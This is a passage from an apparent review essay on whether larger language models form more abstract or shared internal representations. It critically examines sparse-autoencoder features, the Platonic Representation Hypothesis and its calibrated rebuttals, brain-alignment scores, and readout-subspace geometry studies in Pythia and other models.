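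When the final model's autoencoder was applied to earlier checkpoints, fewer than 3% of these concepts were active during the first 1,000 training steps, and more than 99% were active at the end of training. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000. Physics and mathematics concepts appeared early, while no history or biology concepts were active until about step 10,000.

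Features from the first few layers mostly disappeared in the middle of the network and partly returned near the output. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the early and late layers both represent details of particular tokens. A feature's absence from a middle layer may therefore mean only that the model encodes the information differently there.

Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated less than 5% of the concepts, but the model with 410 million activated about 95%. Sawmya and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model needs a minimum capacity to store the concepts.

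That interpretation is doubtful because the team searched the smaller models with the 12B model's autoencoder instead of looking for features in each model separately. They first rotated each smaller model's hidden states to resemble those of the 12B model, which worked much less well for the small models. The correlation between their pairwise similarities and those of the 12B model was only 0.34 for the smallest, and it rose sharply from 410M onwards, the same size at which the concepts appeared. A small model could have its own features for chemistry or law that the 12B model's autoencoder does not detect. The 410M model is also twice as deep as the 160M model, so even a real jump could not be attributed to width alone.

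Training a separate autoencoder for each model size would avoid the rotation but create another problem, because the number of features found depends on the dictionary size. When Sawmya and colleagues increased the number of latents from 512 to 1,024 on the same 12B model, the number that ever became active fell from 211 to 122. A dictionary of fixed size may be too small for a large model's features, while one that grows with the model can find more features simply because it has more latents. The amount of training data also matters, because the autoencoder needs enough examples of a rare feature to learn a latent for it. A fair comparison would vary dictionary size and training budget at every model size and check whether the trend holds.

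A feature with a clear name isn't necessarily abstract. The JavaScript neuron may recognise the language from its characteristic syntax, which would be a very reliable surface cue. One latent in the Pythia study had a perfect score for the label "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis", two subjects with no obvious connection. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee abstraction either, since two models trained on similar text can learn the same shortcut.

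These measurements also don't show that the models use the features. None of the three teams changed a neuron or latent to see whether the model's answers changed as expected. A neuron's output weights show which tokens it could promote, but other neurons may cancel its effect before the model produces an answer.

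## Do different models come to represent inputs alike as they grow?

A hidden state is a pattern across thousands of dimensions, so two models could organise their inputs in much the same way even if none of their neurons matched. Researchers therefore also compare whole representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about the results, that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and improve, whether they train on text, images or other data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, texts and photographs are the shadows, and better models recover more of the world that produced them.

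If the hypothesis is correct, larger models have more abstract representations, because they represent a photograph and its caption alike. Their representations would also be more faithful to the world.

### Scoring the agreement between two models

Researchers compare two models by comparing how each relates inputs to one another. They can't compare hidden states entry by entry, because the widths may differ and the seventh entry in one model doesn't correspond to the seventh entry in the other. Each model produces one vector for each of n inputs, such as the average of a sentence's token vectors. The dot product of the vectors for inputs i and j, written K_ij for one model and L_ij for the other, measures how similarly the model represents them. If one model processes images and the other text, input i is a photograph for the first and its caption for the second.

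Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. After subtracting each model's average vector from all its vectors, it is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all i and j. This is the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products, treated as long lists of numbers. It equals 1 if the tables are proportional, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's vectors does not change it.

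Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only the inputs that each model places closest together:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |A_i ∩ B_i| / k

Here A_i and B_i are the sets of the k inputs nearest to input i in the two models. Suppose k is 3, and an image model places a photograph of a bridge nearest to photographs of a dam, a pier and a ferry. If a language model places the bridge's caption nearest to the captions for the dam, the ferry and a tunnel, the overlap is 2/3. The overlap depends only on which inputs are in the two sets, not on their distances from input i.

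Huh and colleagues switched to mKNN after their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that it may not matter whether two models agree on the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable, but their main evidence still depends on a measure they chose after seeing weak results with another.

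### The evidence, and the step from agreement to reality

With this measure, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed more with each other than weaker models did. They then compared language models with vision models on captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a family of image models, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

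Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why growth might cause convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general models have less room to differ. A larger network can also express more functions, so it is more likely to get close to the best one. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks.

These reasons explain why models might agree with each other. To connect agreement with reality, the team use an idealised world made of a sequence of events, each of which produces an observation. A model learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. For a certain type of training, the best possible representation gives observations a and b a dot product equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

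PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If bridges and rivers occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, then the images occur together exactly as often as the captions and the events do. An image model and a language model that both train perfectly will therefore have the same table of dot products, which describes the statistics of the underlying events.

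The proof depends mainly on the one-to-one assumption, which makes the PMI table identical in every modality (type of data), as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and many photographs fit the same caption. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such cases. They also found that language and vision models agreed more when captions were more detailed, so missing information probably accounts for some of the gap between them.

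### How larger models can agree by chance

Larger models can score higher on measures of similarity even when their representations have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two causes, one related to width and the other to depth.

To see the effect of width on CKA, suppose two models produce independent random vectors with d dimensions for n inputs, and every dimension has variance 1. Any dimension of one model has a true covariance of zero with any dimension of the other. In a sample of n inputs, however, the squared covariance averages about 1/(n − 1). There are d² pairs of dimensions, so the squared covariances add up to about d²/(n − 1). The numerator of CKA is proportional to this total. On the same scale, the denominator is about d when n is much larger than d, which gives

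expected CKA by chance ≈ d/n

With 100,000 inputs, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 at a width of 1,024 and 0.04 at a width of 4,096.

Studies often use only about 1,000 inputs, which is fewer than the width of many models. The approximation then fails because it gives scores above 1, the maximum for CKA, but chance agreement does become much larger. Including the sampling error in the denominator gives an expected score of roughly d/(n + d) for n inputs and a width of d. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at 4,096. Chance scores are lower for real models because their dimensions are correlated, which leaves fewer effective dimensions.

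Chance has a much smaller effect on mKNN. If the second model's neighbours are random, each of the first model's k neighbours has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them. The expected score is therefore

expected mKNN by chance = k/(n − 1)

which does not depend on width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is 0.0098. The score of 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported is about 16 times as high.

Greater depth can raise similarity scores by chance, because researchers rarely know which layers of two models to compare and often report the highest score among all pairs. A 12-layer vision model has 72 layer pairs with the smallest Pythia model, which has 6 layers, and 432 with the largest, which has 36. The highest of 432 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 72. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected excess over the average chance score is at most proportional to √(log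 M), where M is the number of layer pairs. This limit is about 19% higher for 432 pairs than for 72. The true increase is probably smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

### Calibration with shuffled inputs

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure how well the models agree after someone has shuffled the inputs of one of them. A photograph of a bridge might then share a row with the caption for a cat. Any agreement that remains is due to chance, and the scores from many shuffles form a permutation null. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the researchers put the observed score together with the 200 shuffled ones and take the 191st lowest as a threshold c. The calibrated score is

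calibrated score = (s − c)/(1 − c)

where s is the observed score, or zero if s is below c. An observed score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.05/0.75, or 0.067. If the threshold were 0.012, which is more typical of mKNN, the same score would only fall to 0.29.

If the reported score is the highest over all layer pairs, the researchers have to search all the pairs again after each shuffle. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of a model, recompute all the scores, and record the highest.

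Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia as Huh and colleagues had. Calibration lowered the correlation between a pair's linear CKA and the language model's capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of vectors remain after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to the distances between close inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

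They conclude that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, since two models with identical tables of dot products must have identical neighbours, but the reverse need not be true. The evidence Huh and colleagues relied on still holds because it came from mKNN, but the broader conclusion that whole representations are becoming the same loses support.

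The correlation is still moderately positive, at 0.45. The 204 pairs combine only 17 vision models with 12 language models, so they provide much less evidence than 204 independent pairs would.

### Whether calibration can hide a real trend

A reply from October 2026 argues that calibrating the highest score over layers can remove a trend that is really there. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the average CKA between two models with shuffled inputs is

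√(P₁ · P₂)/(n − 1)

where P₁ and P₂ are the participation ratios of the two layers, which measure how many dimensions the vectors effectively use. With 1,024 inputs, two layers that each use 50 effective dimensions have a chance score of about 0.05. If they each use 200, it is about 0.20. Chance scores can therefore vary a lot between layers of the same model.

When a researcher takes the highest score in every shuffle, the threshold depends on the layer pair with the largest chance score, which may not be the pair with the most real agreement. Suppose a small model's best layer pair scores 0.35 and the largest chance score on any pair is 0.10. In a larger model, the best pair scores 0.40, but a different pair has a chance score of 0.35. If each threshold equals the largest chance score, the calibrated result falls from 0.28 to 0.08 even though the best score rose.

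Shi, Han and colleagues tested four families of language models against the same 17 vision models. For each vision model, they calculated the rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA over layers, then averaged the results:

| Language models | Sizes | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56B–7.1B | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7B–30B | 0.68 | −0.85 |
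| OpenLLaMA | 3B–13B | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70M–6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold rose by only 0.0063, so the trend remained. In the other families, the largest chance score grew at least as fast as the raw score. With the comparison fixed at a middle layer or the last layer instead, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. Calibration changed the mKNN trends by no more than 0.06.

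The reversal for LLaMA-1 is large, but that family and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each. No ordering of three sizes can produce a p-value below 1/6, so neither trend is statistically significant. The team predicted that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88. This counts against the explanation that the problem came only from calibrating after the maximum.

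The trends also depend on whether unusually large values in the vectors are clipped. Huh and colleagues clipped them before scaling every vector to length 1. With this preparation, the BLOOMZ trends at a middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN, after subtracting the average shuffled score. When Shi, Han and colleagues left out the clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92, perhaps because a few very large entries can dominate a vector's direction. This reversal makes even the mKNN trend less secure than the calibration results suggest.

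Raw CKA scores that researchers select from many layers are therefore poor evidence that larger models are converging, but the calibrated scores don't rule it out. Whether whole representations become more alike with size is still open.

### Shared neighbours and shared distances

Local agreement might outlast global agreement in these tests because CKA, the global measure, depends on numerical similarities, while mKNN, the local one, depends only on which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates this difference from the one between local and global by adding a global measure that, like mKNN, doesn't compare the sizes of distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which connects all n inputs using n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that appear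 in both models' trees.

After calibration, agreement on these links generally increased with capability, as agreement on neighbours did. You et al. then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the models disagreed about the distance, which weakened both trends. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, globally as well as locally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

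The stricter the distance test, the less the second half of that conclusion means. A shared link earns a credit of exp(−|log(D₁/D₂)|/τ), where D₁ and D₂ are its normalised lengths and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths are 0.5 and 0.6, the link earns 0.83 at τ = 1 but only about 0.00000001 at τ = 0.01, a setting the team call moderate. Independently trained models would be unlikely to pass such a test even if their geometry were quite similar.

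The global half has a weakness too. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, so models that share nearest neighbours automatically share those links. Shi, Han and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind. In nearly every pair of models, the remaining links matched more often than chance, but no trend with model size was established.

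They also checked whether vision and language models rank all the distances between inputs in the same order and only space them differently. If so, a flexible increasing curve should convert one model's distances into the other's much better than a straight line does. The curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy, so the two kinds of model differ in which inputs they place closer together, not just in how they scale the distances.

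### Larger collections of images

All these scores also depend on how many inputs are used to compare the models. In a collection of 1,024 varied images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, a vision model might place the car nearest to another in the same pose, while a language model might place its caption nearest to one that names the same make, so the neighbours would differ even though both are sensible.

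*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv2, an image model, with the 3B OpenLLaMA language model on collections of different sizes. The mKNN score (k = 10) fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million, and most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the team had failed to remove. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The relationship between a language model's capability and its agreement with DINOv2 was clear with 1,024 images but disappeared with a million.

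Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection. When Koepke and colleagues kept that percentage fixed, giving each input 10,000 neighbours in a collection of a million, the scores stayed stable and were again related to capability. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

Shi, Han and colleagues object that the fall in the score is at least partly an effect of scale, since a fixed k covers shorter distances in a larger collection. In their test with up to 16,384 images, each doubling of the collection reduced the typical score between vision and language models by about a third. If neighbours had been chosen at random, each doubling would have halved the score. Pairs of Pythia 410M models trained from different random seeds showed almost no fall. The two teams' measurements agree quite well. Identical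 representations would agree at every scale, so the fall does show that the fine details differ, though some agreement remains there.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, from older ones such as BLOOMZ to recent releases. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with DINOv2 seemed to have levelled off. The trend from the older models was a worse predictor of the newer models' agreement than the newer models' own average. On HellaSwag and Wikitext, which are closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

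Short captions don't fully explain the gap. Using ImageNet images and generated captions of up to 500 words, the team found that agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that point, the rank correlation between vision and language models' pairwise distances was 51–58% of the correlation between vision models. The same ratio was 83–92% for CKA, because a few broad directions that separate the main categories dominate that measure. Two models can therefore have a high CKA score and still differ considerably in detail.

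### Language models and brain activity

Human brains don't learn from web text, so agreement with brain activity might be better evidence of a shared representation of the world. Most studies of this agreement use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to record people's brain activity while they listen to or read a text. Researchers run the same text through a language model and fit a linear regression to predict the activity at each point in the brain from the model's hidden states. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is often called the brain score.

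Larger language models usually predict brain activity better. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) reports that larger models improved prediction by 15%. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) tested 28 language models and found higher correlations with brain activity in the larger ones, especially in the left half of the brain, which usually does more of the language processing.

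A wider model gives the regression more predictors, however, so its advantage may have little to do with what it has learned. *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 fMRI studies by López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), describes a test of this by Lin and others using the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families. Lin's team measured how much more brain activity each trained model explained than an untrained model of the same architecture and width. With this control, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed.

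The review nevertheless concludes that the studies overall support the claim that larger and more capable models align better with the brain. Lin's result makes that hard to accept for studies that don't control for width. Other results in the review suggest that training does contribute to alignment. In one study, GPT-2 models nearly reached their maximum brain score after training on only 100 million words. In another, part of the score remained after researchers controlled for how well the model predicted words. Neither result requires a large model. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) also found that models with 3 billion parameters were large enough to predict brain activity and to reconstruct meaningful text from it.

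CKA has a similar problem when researchers compare models with brains. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Pythia to make their hidden states resemble fMRI responses to 627 sentences. This raised the CKA score from 0.095 to as much as 0.337, but fine-tuning on shuffled responses or random noise still raised it to 0.31. All three models have more dimensions than there were sentences, so they could fit almost any target.

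### Agreement and fidelity

Two models could agree perfectly and both be wrong. If the texts that two language models learned from place Tower Bridge over the Seine, both models will probably place it there too, though it crosses the Thames. Landau and Keren argue that the evidence for convergence is compatible with the much weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Measures such as CKA and mKNN compare how inputs relate to one another in two models, but they don't determine what either model's states represent or whether those states are correct.

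Shared training is a plausible cause of much of the agreement. Language models and vision models learn largely from the same internet, where people choose what to photograph and what to write about. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, which learn from images together with their captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did. The agreement decreased when CLIP models received further training to classify images. This would be expected if the training data and objective shape the representation. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that suit the available hardware, both of which could make models more alike.

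*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a set of hidden states depends on the test inputs as well as the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why two sets agree. Almost any two competent models would agree on inputs that fall into a few obvious groups.

Comparing a model with an independent standard gives better evidence of fidelity. Huh and colleagues compared the distances between colour words in language models with a standard map of how people perceive colours. The two arrangements were similar, and counting which colours occur together in photographs produced roughly the same one. Earlier work they cite found that the resemblance to human perception increased with model size. This supports the idea that larger language models can recover facts about the world from text alone, but only for a small set of concepts with a simple structure.

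For most concepts, the neighbour test is too coarse to distinguish a surface cue from an abstract representation. Suppose one photograph shows a bridge over a river, and another shows a bridge over a railway beside a river. Both would probably be among the 1% of images nearest to a photograph of a third bridge, in both a vision model and a language model. The two models could therefore agree on all the neighbours even if neither encodes what the bridge crosses.

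## Where in the network, and in what shape, do larger models hold information?

Similarity scores compare one model's hidden states with another's. Researchers can also ask whether a single model's states are arranged in a way that suits predicting the next token. Some differences between hidden states change the prediction a lot, while others barely affect it. If larger models organise information better, more of the distance between their states might lie along directions that affect the prediction.

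### Distances and the readout

In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, Xu introduced a test of this idea called Subspace PGA. The directions in the state that the unembedding matrix uses to compute token scores, or logits, form its readout subspace. The test measures whether the distances between states in a layer align with that subspace more than with random subspaces of equal size.

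Suppose a layer holds states for three texts, one about a bridge over a river, one about a bridge over a stream and one about a bridge over a railway. Within the readout subspace, the river and stream states are 1 unit apart, and the river and railway states are 3 units apart. A direction orthogonal to that subspace separates river from stream by 10 units and river from railway by 1. The full distances are then √(1 + 100), or about 10, and √(9 + 1), or about 3.2. The river state is now closer to the railway state than to the stream state, although the differences that the readout picks up are unchanged.

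Xu tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. The models' intermediate layers aligned with the readout far more than chance would produce, with peak scores 9 to 24 standard deviations above the average for random subspaces. In models with a width of 1,024 or less, the late layers gradually became less aligned during training, even as the loss kept improving. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept this alignment throughout training.

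The z-scores don't show how strong the alignment is, and width alone can change them. Take a random subspace that covers a fraction f of a model's d dimensions. On average it contains a fraction f of any given vector's squared length, with a standard deviation of

√(2f(1 − f)/(d + 2))

For f = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.013 at a width of 1,024 and 0.0066 at 4,096. If the readout subspace contained 18% of the squared length instead of 10%, the z-score would be 6 at the smaller width and 12 at the larger one. The effect is weaker in real models, because their dimensions are correlated, but it still makes peak z-scores hard to compare across sizes. The decline in the late layers is better evidence, because a model's width stays fixed during training.

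### Whether limited capacity explains the decline

Xu attributes the decline to a capacity trade-off. In the small models, a few dominant directions move away from the readout subspace and hide the predictive structure, much as the extra direction did in the bridge example. When Xu removed the dominant directions, the alignment returned.

That is good evidence of masking but much weaker evidence of limited capacity. A model that had run out of capacity should lose some predictive information, but here the structure survived and the loss kept falling. Limited capacity also doesn't yet explain why a narrow model moves its dominant directions away from the readout and a wide one doesn't.

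The design of the Pythia suite rules out some other explanations. The boundary falls between the 410M model, with a width of 1,024 dimensions, and the 1B model, with a width of 2,048. The 1B model has fewer layers and heads than the 410M model and the same learning rate, so extra layers, extra heads or a different learning rate can't explain why it kept its alignment. The 1.4B model also kept its alignment, and it has the same depth and head count as the 410M model.

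Training exposure remains a serious alternative explanation to width. The 410M model saw roughly 730 tokens per parameter, but the 1B model saw only 300. Since the small models lost their alignment gradually, the larger ones might lose it too if they trained for longer. The 410M model reached 300 tokens per parameter after about 123 billion tokens, so comparing its checkpoint from that point with the finished 1B model would help separate the two explanations.

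Other evidence also suggests that a model's geometry depends on its stage of training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of hidden states, roughly the number of dimensions they use, and how unevenly the variance is spread over those dimensions. They found the same sequence of three phases during pretraining in Pythia models from 160M to 12B and OLMo models from 1B to 7B. The measures did not move steadily in one direction, so two finished models could differ because they had reached different points in the sequence. However, Xu reports that such measures do not detect the late-layer decline, so these phases can't explain it directly.

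A representation can also get worse late in training. This happened in the longest run of the simplicial-sequence study by Farrugia-Roberts, which varied training steps rather than parameters. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer, which cannot express the ideal representation exactly, may pass close to it during training and then converge on a slightly different one that is farther away. A larger network might converge closer to the ideal, but Farrugia-Roberts leaves that question for future work.

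Training settings can also change the readout. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that settings such as batch size influence the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. A higher rank tended to go with better performance but didn't guarantee it. Xu's explanation would be more convincing if someone trained several models at each width with different settings and the narrow ones always lost their alignment.

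An effect can also appear only above a certain model size because measurements are noisier in small models. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) examined how the curvature of Pythia's representations relates to their ability to predict brain activity. Within a given stage of training, the relationship was consistently detectable only in larger models, such as Pythia 1B. The paper suggests that it was detectable there because the signal-to-noise ratio was better. If so, smaller models may have the same relationship.

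### When distance is a poor guide to prediction

The preprint record carried Xu's abstract in May, but by November 2026 it held a different paper, Xu (2026), *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. The replacement weakens the assumption that distances reveal what matters in a model, though it doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong.

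Suppose a model considers "river" and "railway" equally likely after "The old bridge crosses the". If the logit for "river" rises by a small amount ε and the logit for "railway" falls by ε, the squared change in the logits is 2ε². The same change to two very unlikely tokens also has a squared size of 2ε², but it hardly affects the prediction. For small changes, the shift in the predicted distribution, measured by its KL divergence, is approximately

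½ Var_p(δℓ)

where δℓ is the list of logit changes and the variance weights each token by its probability. This is ε²/2 for the two likely tokens and nearly zero for the unlikely ones.

Xu tested whether this matters in practice by changing the final hidden state along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. In all ten models tested, including the same seven Pythia sizes, these edits moved the logits less than random edits of equal length, but changed the prediction and the loss several times as much on average. These directions contain a large share of the difference between the two leading candidate tokens, so a small movement along them can change which token the model predicts.

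A test that defines the readout as the directions the unembedding matrix amplifies most would therefore miss some of the most consequential ones. Xu found the effect at every model size but measured it only at the final hidden state. A change at an earlier layer still has to pass through further computation.

Euclidean distance also depends on both the angle between two states and their lengths, which may have different roles. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found that in late layers, the angles between states follow the similarity of their predictions, while the lengths carry information about the context that does not determine the prediction. Two states could therefore be far apart because their lengths differ and still lead to nearly the same next-token prediction. Repeating Subspace PGA with angles instead of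 Euclidean distances would show whether differences in length account for part of the late-layer decline.

A model's behaviour does not determine the distances between its hidden states. Someone could multiply every state at one layer by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that read those states. The model would give the same outputs, but the distances between those states could change. The distances researchers observe therefore depend partly on how training happened to arrange the coordinates.

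For this reason, Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compares the models' output probabilities instead. The Fisher–Rao distance between two next-token distributions p and q is

d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

up to a choice of scale. Each model gets a table of these distances for the same set of texts, and Picozzi measures how similarly two models rank the pairs of texts. Across ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between hidden states in the middle layers.

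Picozzi also compared Pythia's completions of 512 sentences with those that people gave. The average squared distance between their meanings fell by only about 12%, from about 0.34 for the 70M model to 0.30 for the 2.8B model, which has 40 times as many parameters. The trend held in a second dataset, with 64,000 human responses at 640 points in five stories. The way the models arranged the sentences relative to one another matched people's arrangement about equally well at all six sizes, with a corrected score of about 0.82 to 0.85.

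The improvement may come from better prediction rather than size itself. Picozzi used Pythia models and checkpoints to fit a relationship between prediction error and agreement with human completions. Without refitting, the agreement it predicted for OLMo checkpoints and five other models had a correlation of 0.76 with the measured agreement. These comparisons are not direct evidence about the shape of the hidden states, because many internal arrangements can produce the same probabilities.

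### Differences between subjects and model families

The effect of size on internal shape may depend on what a model is processing. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) tracked the final-layer hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B while the models wrote out their reasoning, collecting more than 25,000 trajectories in total across four subjects. One measure was d₉₅, the number of principal components (perpendicular directions of greatest variation) needed to capture 95% of the variance.

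For legal reasoning, d₉₅ fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. Movement from the first state to the last also became more consistent between problems, with average cosine similarity rising from 0.72 to 0.94. For science, d₉₅ barely changed, from 237 to 235, and for mathematics it was 501 in both models. States from programming problems formed more distinct clusters in the larger model. Anderson concludes that size reorganises reasoning in some subjects but not others.

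The value 501 occurs three times among the six figures for law, science and mathematics, as would happen if the method could not return a higher number. If so, we can't tell from the mathematics result whether anything changed. Anderson also reports that the ratio of global to local dimensions in legal reasoning dropped from about 10 to about 1, and that local dimensions were about 20 to 25 everywhere. But 274 divided by 20 to 25 is about 11 to 14, so either the ratio uses a different definition of global dimension or one of the figures is wrong.

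The two models also come from different releases, and each processed its own answers. If the 70B model followed a more uniform template in its legal answers, its states would vary less and move in more similar directions, regardless of what it had learned about law. Running both models on identical text would remove the difference in text.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for a different shape, a tree. Distances that follow a tree would suit information organised in nested categories. For any four points, there are three ways to divide them into two pairs. Add the two distances in each division and call the largest total s₃ and the second largest s₂. The departure from a tree is then

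δ = ½(s₃ − s₂)

which is zero if the distances fit a tree exactly. Yang and colleagues divide δ by the greatest distance among the points, so that models with larger hidden states don't automatically get larger scores.

One study made over 800,000 measurements on ten models. From 1.5B to 7B parameters, the median final-layer score fell by 0.029 in the general Qwen2.5 models and rose by 0.035 in the versions specialised for mathematics. Differences among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were much larger, with medians from 0.429 to 0.633. In the general 7B model, final-layer scores were 0.32 to 0.45 lower than middle-layer scores, depending on the kind of text.

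The calculation can't be exactly as Yang and colleagues describe it. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, s₃ is 2.83, s₂ is 2, and the greatest distance is 1.41, which gives a score of 0.29. Ptolemy's inequality and the triangle inequality together imply that no four points in Euclidean space can score higher. Some studies double the ratio, but that raises the limit only to 0.59. Yet the atlas uses Euclidean distances and reports scores as high as 0.996. Until this discrepancy is resolved, its finding that size matters less than family, layer and subject is plausible but provisional.

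### Three meanings of "distributed"

Larger models are often said to hold information in a more distributed way, which can mean that it is spread across layers, attention heads or the entries of a hidden state. For example, one head might supply the information that a bridge crosses a river, and the residual stream might then carry it through twenty layers along a direction that involves every entry. That information is localised in one head but distributed over layers and dimensions. *Architecture, Not Scale* studied heads, and its results depended more on the type of attention than on model size.

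For dimensions, a simple measure is the effective number of entries that a direction uses. If v is a direction of length 1 with entries vᵢ, this number is

N = 1/Σ vᵢ⁴

This measure is 1 for a direction that uses a single entry and m, the model's width, for one that uses all entries equally. For a random direction it is about m/3, or 341 at a width of 1,024 and 1,365 at 4,096. Wider models would therefore appear to spread their concepts over more dimensions even if their directions were random, so a fair comparison has to allow for width.

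### Spread over layers

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how concepts are distributed across layers in models that process images and text. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the difference between the model's hidden states. They added this average to the hidden states at one layer at a time and recorded how often the model mentioned the concept.

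The distribution uniformity index (DUI) summarises the results across layers. It is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The DUI is near 0 if the edit works at only one layer and 1 if it works equally well at all of them. If the edit works equally well at half the layers and not at all at the others, the DUI is about 0.5. Because the index is relative to depth, extra layers do not automatically raise it.

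Only two of the families they tested included more than one size:

| Type of concept | Qwen3-VL, 8B → 32B | Gemma 3, 4B → 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, such as a cat | 0.089 → 0.083 | 0.012 → 0.099 |
| Visual styles, such as a cartoon | 0.164 → 0.157 | 0.523 → 0.443 |
| Emotions, such as happiness | 0.525 → 0.272 | 0.306 → 0.314 |
| Abstract concepts, such as justice | 0.299 → 0.411 | 0.307 → 0.410 |

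Deng and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to localise the first three types more tightly and spread abstract concepts over more layers. The results for abstract concepts fit this conclusion in both families. The evidence for tighter localisation is weaker, because two of the six comparisons show the opposite, including objects in Gemma 3, and two of the decreases are smaller than 0.01.

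Abstract concepts were also hard to elicit. In Qwen3-VL 32B, the edit succeeded at most 16% of the time, slightly less than in the 8B model. If a model sometimes mentions danger or justice without any edit, those mentions would add a similar amount at every layer and raise the DUI. Subtracting the rate without an edit would correct for this. The result also depends on how the effect is measured. Using the change in the concept's logit instead of what the model wrote gave an average DUI of 0.93 for objects and 0.94 for abstract concepts, so objects no longer looked localised. But these logit changes ranged from about 10⁻⁴ to 10²¹, so they are hard to trust.

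Even a reliable increase in the DUI would not show that a model stores pieces of a concept in many layers. The residual stream carries information forward, so one stored feature could make the edit effective at many consecutive layers. Each edit also used a single direction, so the experiment did not test whether abstract concepts need more dimensions.

### Where information is easiest to read

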